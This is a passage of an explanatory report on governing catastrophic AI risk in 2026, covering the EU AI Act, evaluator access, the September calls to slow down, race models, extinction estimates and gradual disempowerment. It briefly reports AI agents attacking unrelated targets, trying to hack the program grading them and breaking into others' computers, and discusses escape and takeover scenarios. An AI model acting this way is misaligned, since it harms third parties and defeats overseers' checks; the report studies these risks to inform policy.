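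The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can examine a model itself, order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

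The Act does not require a particular number of deaths before a risk counts as systemic. Its code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. Signatories also agree to file a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including theft of a model's weights. But the Commission cannot stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States, and a model can do harm in Europe without being on sale there.

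In early December 2026, the Californian and European rules are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect within weeks. No federal statute appears to have displaced the state laws. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress could override them, and in his November essay Amodei proposes principles for a federal law that does not yet exist.

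### Fifty deaths and eight billion

SB 53 treats every risk above its threshold of 50 people alike. A company that found a 1 per cent chance of an accident killing 60 people and a 1 per cent chance of one killing everybody would have the same duties for both. The low threshold is not a fault in itself, since it also covers extinction, and a law that applied only to extinction would leave prosecutors arguing over probabilities that nobody can measure.

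SB 53 also sets no limit on the risk a developer may take. It requires developers to explain how they decide whether to release a model, but leaves the decision to them. A developer could publish an honest assessment that its new model had a one in ten chance of escaping human control, release the model and still comply with the law, provided its own framework allowed this.

The fines can't make up for that. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of liability would have lost $17.5 billion by halving its risk of catastrophe. At $1 million per violation, it would have to be certain of 17,500 fines to match that loss. Even the European maximum might not deter a company that expected to earn far more by reaching the market first.

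Defenders of these laws can reply that fines are a small part of how they work. Damages deter a company only if someone survives to collect them, while a duty to test and publish applies before any harm occurs. Such a duty can meet the first two conditions for ordinary mitigation in advance, because people learn about the danger and its source while they can still respond. The Manhattan Project's ignition calculation was secret, but under SB 53 the public would at least see a summary of the risk assessment for a new model. Employees, investors, insurers and other governments could act on that summary, and a company might take precautions to avoid publishing something embarrassing.

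Legal scholars have reached a similar conclusion about much smaller harms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines British and European regulation of online platforms, personal data and financial services, where regulators usually hold a business responsible for risks it can foresee and control. A bank that uses an AI agent may be unable to foresee or control the risks, because the company that trained the model has the knowledge the bank needs. Reed and colleagues conclude that checking afterwards is ineffective with autonomous AI and that regulation has to reach developers too, but they warn against putting the whole burden on developers.

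The reply is right about timing, but how much it achieves depends on whether anyone outside the company can tell if a published assessment is correct. METR compared the two versions of Anthropic's August report and thought the public one understated how much AI research had sped up, which an ordinary reader could not have known. California's Office of Emergency Services has a similar problem because it relies mainly on what developers send it, and SB 53 gives it no power to test models itself.

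### Who can check a developer

Outside evaluators can do more than a regulator who receives only a summary, but the developer sets the terms of their review. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. For its later work on automated research, METR won the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material. Anthropic has since given METR and other outside evaluators what it calls "employee-like access", which is an improvement, although Anthropic could end it.

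Employees see more of a company than any visitor does, and Anthropic's policy relies on them as a check. It requires the company to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 staff, accept anonymous complaints and protect people who make them. All staff with regular clearance could read the complete reports until July 2026, when Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

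A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile this kind of check can be. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

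Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence and can say that publishing it would reveal the secrets it is trying to protect. The company has good reasons to protect them, since a leak could help a competitor or a foreign government build dangerous models sooner. If the researchers did pass on information they had no right to share, OpenAI could fairly object even if their motives were good. Whichever account is true, other employees now know that they can be dismissed over a conversation with an outside evaluator, and some will probably be more careful about what they pass on.

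SB 53 might not have protected the three researchers even if their account is correct. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but METR is a private organisation. To be protected, an employee also needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger. Much of what an evaluator needs to hear is less definite, such as that a test was too easy or that a model seemed to know it was being watched.

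Illinois's audits may help from 2028, because large developers will no longer be able to avoid outside scrutiny altogether. Their value will depend on what the auditors can examine. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of whether it follows its own policy, but limits the review to procedure. Such a review could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without assessing whether the models described in those reports were safe.

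## The calls to slow down AI development in September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business and the chairman of Google DeepMind agreed that AI development should slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a new generation of models.

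### From a resignation to a White House accord

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they expected nobody else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take.

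Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

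Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), for two reasons. First, AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

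He thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026 the models were worth studying, and he argued that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the others followed quickly. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay's direction correct, though he thought the details needed work. Although they agreed on a direction, the people asking for a slowdown that week wanted quite different things.

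| Who | What they asked for | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Agreements on pace between American companies | Preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A pause in AI development and a ban on superintelligence | Congress would have to pass a law |
| Dario Amodei | Outside evaluators inside each company, shared limits on speed, then agreements with rival governments | Democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over China |
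| Sam Altman | Slower progress than would otherwise be possible, and federal safety standards | Progress would still be rapid, and companies need not wait for a law |

Chinese open-weight models trail the best public American ones by only a few months. If the lead is anywhere near that short, democracies acting alone could not gain the year or two Amodei wants without falling behind. They would have to either lengthen the lead, which is one purpose of the chip export controls he supports, or get China to slow down too.

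President Trump responded to the calls on 29 September, when he met technology executives at the White House. The meeting produced a promise of better supervision instead of a slowdown. Six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the terms binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

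### What the companies did next

Anthropic promised on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and by November it had begun working with them. That month it also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and then announced the six-week delay to its next models. It was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout.

OpenAI called off its own 2026 share sale. Altman said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. He also said OpenAI would bring in evaluators, as Anthropic had. In October, however, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved one man's contact with METR. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at the end of September.

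None of the November releases broke a promise. Amodei had written that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. Altman had said that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", which commits OpenAI to very little and is almost impossible to check, since nobody outside the company knows how fast it could have gone. A promise about pace needs to include a number, or at least a test that a model must pass before the next one begins training.

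David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic on the day of the essay to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the companies already ahead. The companies did more than call for a slowdown, since the delays and the postponed share sale cost them money. But two leading developers who said in September that the pace was dangerous were still releasing stronger models ten weeks later. Sacks's explanation for this is only one of several.

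### Why a company that fears AI may still build it

The Hugging Face incident was a warning to every developer, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that share the safety benefit. This can deter even companies that take the danger seriously from slowing down.

Suppose that two companies can each either race or pause. Each one that races adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys both. If only one races, it gains 5 at the other's expense, and each company values its own survival at 200. One company's results, in the same units, are:

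| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 0 | −7 |
| **Company races** | 3 | −4 |

A company that races alone gains 5 in business but bears a 1 per cent risk of losing 200, so its expected gain is 5 − 2 = 3. Its rival loses 5 in business and bears the same risk, for an expected loss of 7. If both race, neither gains any business and each bears a 2 per cent risk, for an expected loss of 4. Racing therefore leaves a company better off by 3 whatever its rival does. So both race, although both would have preferred that both pause.

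Nobody in this example is lying about the danger or wants to take the risk. This weakens the common argument that people like Hubinger cannot believe there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction if they keep working for an AI company. Stanciuc makes the same point about Anthropic, calling its position a trap rather than hypocrisy.

The trap holds only while companies value survival at less than 500. Racing adds an expected loss of 1 per cent of that value, so above 500 the loss exceeds the 5 at stake and a company does better to pause. Two beliefs can keep a company racing even if it values survival at more than a hundred times a commercial advantage, as one might expect anyone sane to do. The first is that its own models are safer. A company that values survival at 1,000 should pause if it adds a 1 per cent risk, but will race if it thinks its own models add only 0.4 per cent, since 0.004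 × 1,000 = 4, which is less than 5. The second is that its rival's victory would be a calamity, which puts the stake far above 5. At a stake of 50 and a 1 per cent risk, the company races unless it values survival at more than 5,000.

Anthropic holds something like both beliefs. In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. He also relies on the company's good example to make rivals more careful, an effect the two-company table leaves out.

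The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that this influence makes up for a faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that a company racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety pushes its rivals to compete on both. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about how much safety the best current methods provide, and the race leaves little time to find out.

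### Rivals, enmity and information

A real developer chooses how careful to be, not just whether to race or pause as in the example. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), models that choice. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's level of precaution.

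Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winning team gets 1 and a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a losing team gets 0, the same as in a disaster.

Suppose two such bitter enemies know each other's skill, and one leads by 0.2. The team behind has nothing to lose, so it would drop all its precautions if that let it win. The leader can therefore set its precaution no higher than 0.2 without risking defeat, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A bigger lead would lower that chance. If the two were only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), the team behind would be less willing to risk disaster, and the leader could raise its precaution to 0.4.

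When teams know nobody's skill, even their own, each settles on a precaution of 1/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and skill ranges from 0 to 1. For bitter enemies, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More rivals make disaster more likely because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less reason to protect the prize. Information about rivals also makes disaster more likely, which surprised Armstrong and his co-authors. A team that can see a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front. Halving the enmity between teams cuts the 67 per cent to about 42 and the 50 per cent to zero. Making skill matter more than haste also helps. If skill ranged from 0 to 2, two uninformed enemies would take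 every precaution.

These percentages come from a hypothetical contest and are not forecasts about Anthropic or OpenAI. In the model, only the winning team can cause a disaster, and all the teams choose once, with no chance to make a deal. That last assumption matters for the result about information, because rivals who want to agree on a slower pace need to see whether the others are keeping to it. Still, the public tests on which companies compare their models do seem likely to intensify a race. It would help if companies could learn about each other's precautions without learning exactly how far ahead their rivals were, and evaluators who work inside several companies might make that possible.

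### More than 10 per cent

Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent frightened people more than anything else that week. A 10 per cent chance that all eight billion people die is an expected toll of 800 million deaths. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that the figure was "not unreasonable", but surveys and forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
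|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills everyone | Ten years | More than 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe loss of power | No date | 5% |
| AI experts in a tournament, 2022 | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | AI causes extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |

The figures for groups are medians. The second row comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers. A differently worded question, about losing control of AI, produced a median of 10 per cent. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes the tournament, whose superforecasters had excellent records on short-range questions about politics and economics.

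If the risk estimated in the tournament were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the risk in a single decade would be about 0.4 per cent for the experts and 0.05 per cent for the superforecasters. Hubinger's estimate is at least 25 times the first figure and 200 times the second. An even spread is a crude assumption, since the danger might be concentrated in the years when AI first overtakes people. The tournament also took place before ChatGPT existed.

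Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the institute, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a good reason to distrust their low estimates of extinction risk a little, but underestimating AI's progress in mathematics does not mean they were wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

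The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues appears to support Hubinger, but its high figures were for catastrophes far smaller than extinction. None of the figures can be averaged with the others, because they are answers to different questions.

Nobody can check these forecasts against a track record either. If a weather forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them. But there is only one human species, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if it died out. Survival would be only weak evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose someone in 2026 thinks that Hubinger's 10 per cent and the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent are equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the odds between them shift only from 50:50 to about 47:53.

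People can test some of the steps that lead to the estimate, such as whether models conceal their aims, whether monitors catch them and how quickly AI research is speeding up. The results should raise or lower a careful estimate. But they can't show how likely a system that escapes control is to kill everybody, and estimates differ most on this last step.

### Vague dangers and convenient warnings

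The number may be less important than whether it means anything. Sebastian Benthall, who favours regulating AI, complained two days after the resignation that the danger was too vague to assess. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula from risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Everyone is exposed to the risk, but "AI" describes the hazard poorly. People who fear extinction often name something else that would do the killing, such as an engineered virus or nuclear weapons. Whether a virus could kill everyone is a question for biologists, and AI researchers have no special authority on it. Benthall argues that if such a virus is possible, someone might design it later without AI, so anyone who fears it should demand better public health and stronger laws against making viruses at all.

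He is right about the expertise, and public health deserves the money whatever one thinks of AI. The argument that AI only makes a virus arrive sooner is weaker, because a virus that arrives ten years early may come before the defences are ready, and AI could also greatly increase the number of people able to make one.

Benthall's formula is less suited to a misaligned system, because the system itself would look for vulnerabilities. He asks what we know from history, economics and engineering about one group dominating another, and who would pay the electricity bill while an AI did so. Anyone who predicts an AI takeover ought to answer those questions, but few have done so in detail. The break-ins of 2026 provide a small part of the answer, since models got into other people's computers without anyone's permission, but that is far short of ruling or killing everyone.

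The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best, and the builders have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose creations are so clever that they are dangerous. Claiming that a product might end the world also implies that it is powerful, which may appeal to investors. Quartz wrote that Amodei had delivered an earlier essay "from a podium built out of venture capital", and Benthall points out that the September warnings came just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares.

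A company head's interests are a reason to discount what he says, whether he argues for or against a slowdown. Amodei gains if the public thinks Anthropic is the careful company, and he might gain from rules that small competitors could not afford to follow, but he would lose from a rule that stopped Anthropic's most profitable models. Coxon says executives sound more worried in private than in the press, which is the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were a sales pitch, but outsiders cannot verify private remarks.

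The objection also fits some of the people involved badly. Bostrom was writing about extinction from AI long before any of these companies had a product to sell. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. They may still be wrong, perhaps because they share the habits of thought that Ball describes. But to show that, a critic has to find a flaw in their argument, and pointing to a motive doesn't do that. People who think the companies are exaggerating and people who think they are reckless can both want someone outside the companies to examine the models.

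### What would bind rivals

In the two-company example, a penalty of more than 3 for racing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. If the authorities caught only one violator in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 30. Early detection could make a penalty unnecessary. If evaluators reported a violation soon enough to keep the company's gain below 2, the risk of disaster would outweigh that gain, and pausing would be the better choice even without a fine.

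The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could detect a breach but could not impose a penalty. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, interviewed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), said that independent auditing remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" measure until the companies settle and publish their commitments.

Companies also risk breaking competition law if they agree to hold back products, so Amodei wants the government to exempt them. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would then write the rules for everybody. Cohere competes with those companies, but an agreement among the leading companies to limit the speed of progress could indeed protect their lead.

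In November Amodei proposed putting such duties into American law, including risk assessments, audits, evaluators and a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He would let states set stricter rules and, as Mowshowitz quotes him, keep companies liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. Unlike a pledge, a law could penalize companies that break it, but it could not bind a developer in China.

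Amodei described four levels of agreement between governments, which Huamani and Chan set out from easiest to hardest. Countries could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release. They could limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, much as Cold War treaties capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. Or they could slow or pause development as a whole. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, considered the necessary cooperation "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. The United States and China have, however, taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

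On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

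The G20 is a sensible forum because both the United States and China belong to it. Disclosure and independent checks would make it easier to notice a country that was racing ahead. But none of the four subjects is a limit on the speed of development, and the G20 cannot punish a member that ignores what it has signed. A parliamentary committee had called for a British AI law in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). If every government waits for the others, governments will face the same problem as the companies.

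Governments that wait to restrain AI may also lose the ability to do so. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper published in August by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines what could cause that loss. It starts from a possible international agreement under which states would ban training above a certain amount of computation, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and inspect one another. People could still use existing models.

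Such an agreement is conceivable because training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, and only a few factories make them. Running the finished model takes only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch far more computers. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy of a model is gone.

Barnett sorts the possible losses by how easily governments could undo them. Governments could persuade a reluctant state to accept inspections, as the Americans and Soviets did for nuclear weapons despite deep distrust, or reduce the political influence of AI companies. They would struggle to recover chips that had spread around the world. They could almost never undo the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of a more efficient way to train one.

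By various estimates, the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would therefore need only 100 in a little over six years at the lowest rate, or in less than two at the highest. Governments that could now enforce a limit by monitoring a few dozen large data centres would by then have to monitor small businesses.

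The paper recommends starting with measures well short of a halt: locating existing chips, building location trackers into new ones, keeping the supply chain concentrated, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China. These would be much less burdensome than a pause, but they still carry a danger, because a government that can locate and monitor every large computer has a great deal of power over researchers and businesses. Barnett argues for acting early on the grounds that nobody will recognise the point of no return until after passing it, but the same uncertainty means that nobody can show the measures are needed yet.

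One loss that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse may happen soon. The paper counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor, even if it could not harm anyone itself. In November, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated research, based partly on models it had not yet built. If those models can do what Anthropic expects, governments that want to restrain AI will have to control who may run a model as well as who may train one.

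## Gradual loss of human influence

The treaty Barnett outlined would limit how companies train new models, but people could keep using existing ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the ordinary use of steadily improving AI could end in an existential catastrophe. Companies, governments and individuals would hand over one task after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until people had little say in their own future. No system would have to escape, deceive anyone or attack. This scenario is a harder test of the three-step argument than a sudden takeover, because it could happen even if every developer did its job well.

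### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies, states and cultures give most people at least part of what they want. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on people. A company needs staff, a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a culture needs people to write its songs and pass on its beliefs. Being needed gives people some influence even where they have no vote, since a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

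The rest of their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgement in most roles.
2. Organisations that hand work over to AI gain an advantage, so their reluctant competitors follow.
3. As institutions need people less, people lose the influence that came from being needed. Their deliberate influence shrinks too, because people without wages buy less.
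4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.
5. Changes in the economy, the state and culture reinforce each other.
6. People end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial precedent. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, compares the scenario to "rentier states", whose governments get most of their income from oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia and Oman are more useful comparisons than Venezuela, another of the paper's examples, because many of their citizens live comfortably but have very little political power. The paper is wrong to claim that most people in those two countries live in abject poverty. People in a heavily automated country might also live comfortably with little power,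 and would have to hope that government payments continued. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a government that needs its workers less does not necessarily stop listening to them.

Human influence could start to weaken well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are faster, but their human members mostly pass on the AI's judgements, important work could stop reflecting human values even though people still appear to be doing it.

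Evidence from workplaces is thin. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes an MIT report on more than 20 companies, in which workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand. Supervisors can keep a good deal of influence, but the article also cites a warning by Margaret Mitchell and two co-authors that people who must repeatedly approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and may lose the skills they need to judge those actions. Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or timetable for their scenario.

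### A chain through the economy, the state and culture

Suppose an insurance company replaces most of its claims staff with AI. This cuts its costs, and its rivals replace their staff too. The former staff earn less and AI companies earn more, so the government collects less tax from workers and more from AI companies and their owners. When unions ask for limits on automation, ministers have more tax revenue to lose by agreeing, and the AI companies have more money to spend on lobbying. The proposal fails, and hospitals and government offices automate too.

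People with less work spend more time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment, whose makers profit when customers depend on these products. Their children grow up thinking it is normal for AI to make most decisions, and fewer of them object to the next round of automation. Kulveit and colleagues draw an analogy with the tobacco industry, which used its wealth to influence politics and culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes the same loop as starting in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. A distorted culture leads to bad politics, then to bad economic regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts the culture further.

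Whether such a loop runs out of control depends on the strength of its links. Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100 points of influence over the economy and automation takes 10. Each point lost in the economy leads to a loss of 0.8 points in politics, each point lost in politics leads to a loss of 0.8 in culture, and each point lost in culture leads to a further loss of 0.8 in the economy. The original 10-point loss therefore causes a further economic loss of 10 × 0.8³, or about 5 points, after one trip around the loop. Later losses are smaller, and the total comes to about 20. If each link has a strength of 1.1 instead, every loss is larger than the one before, and the first five add up to 96 of the 100 points. Nobody has measured the real links well enough to say which case is closer to the truth.

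### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the cause would be an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) had already suggested that existing kinds of AI could worsen other known existential risks, but could also help people deal with them.

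Kasirzadeh's model treats the world as a network of economic, political and military systems that depend on each other. A disturbance in one system spreads to connected systems, whose failures can then make the original problem worse. Each round leaves the network less able to correct itself. Past a threshold, even a modest shock can suddenly push the whole network into a different state.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda and constant surveillance have destroyed much of the public's trust, cyberattacks have become routine, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Because people no longer know which reports to believe, governments struggle to restore order and are too busy at home to help one another. Regional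 conflicts grow into larger wars. If society had been healthier before the attack, it might have caused only a terrible month.

In Kulveit's scenario, people could lose control of what happens next without a collapse of this kind. Factories could still be running, and everyone could still have enough to eat.

Erosion could matter more than the final shock, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that in a healthy society, a blackout on this scale would lead to permanent collapse one time in 10,000. The story contains five kinds of damage: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic upheaval, and violations of rights. If each one triples the chance of collapse, all five raise it to 3⁵ = 243 in 10,000, or about 2.4 per cent. Repairing any one of them would cut the risk by two thirds, to about 0.8 per cent. But if each kind of damage adds one in 10,000,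 the total risk is six in 10,000, and repairing one cuts it by only a sixth. Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore much more important if harms multiply each other's effects, and she acknowledges that researchers still need better methods for calculating how they combine.

### Everyday harms on the way to an existential one

If the accumulative hypothesis is right, existential risks differ less from everyday harms than the first step of the argument suggests. Extinction still differs from identity theft because nobody recovers from it. But the two kinds of harm could share causes, and a regulator who reduced fraud, manipulation and attacks on power grids would also reduce existential risk. The second step is weaker too, because ordinary mitigation can work on the early harms, which leave victims, evidence and people able to respond.

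Ordinary mitigation works less well on the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe. When an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, it may break no law, its customers may pay less, and no court would award damages for a tiny reduction in humanity's influence. As with Smuha's societal harms, hardly anyone would notice the loss or be able to trace its cause. Ordinary mitigation also relies on courts, elections and public pressure, which would weaken as people lost influence, so a remedy that might have worked early on could fail later.

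### When every model does as it is told

The third step, that managing the risk depends largely on frontier developers, has a more serious problem. A developer can train, test, monitor and withdraw its models, but it mostly uses those powers when a model does something harmful or unintended. In this scenario the models do what their users ask. They cut the insurer's costs and speed up a government office's decisions, and a test for dangerous capabilities or misalignment would find nothing wrong. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said on a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that he thinks humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals.

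A well-designed AI system might warn its users that replacing people with AI would gradually reduce human influence. But a company that heeded the warning and kept its human staff would lose ground to its competitors, just as an AI developer would if it slowed down alone.

Most of the remedies therefore depend on others, such as researchers and governments. According to EconoTimes, Kulveit and colleagues propose that researchers track AI's share of economic output and its part in major corporate decisions, culture, lawmaking and the courts. Governments could require human oversight, limit AI's autonomy in some areas and tax the revenue it produces. These measures would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and tempt people to evade them, and they might not work well without international coordination. *Position* recommends that governments tax tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies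 measure use of their models. It urges governments to do this before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

*Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Jay Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, calling for "a whole-of-society approach". That is hard to organise because nobody in particular is responsible for it. Outsiders can only estimate how much work AI models do and in which industries, so developers could help by publishing those figures. But developers earn money from each task that people hand over, so they are poorly placed to judge when people should stop handing over tasks.

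### Whether people would push back

One objection is that people would notice and change course. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards disaster almost unopposed. The feedback loops in their accounts only make matters worse, whereas people have often fought technologies that threatened their way of life. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks they may organise better than the Luddites did.

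He also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union might cushion workers against job losses, and China's government could control how companies use AI. Fear of very powerful AI might even cause an upheaval that changed its development before it arrived, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

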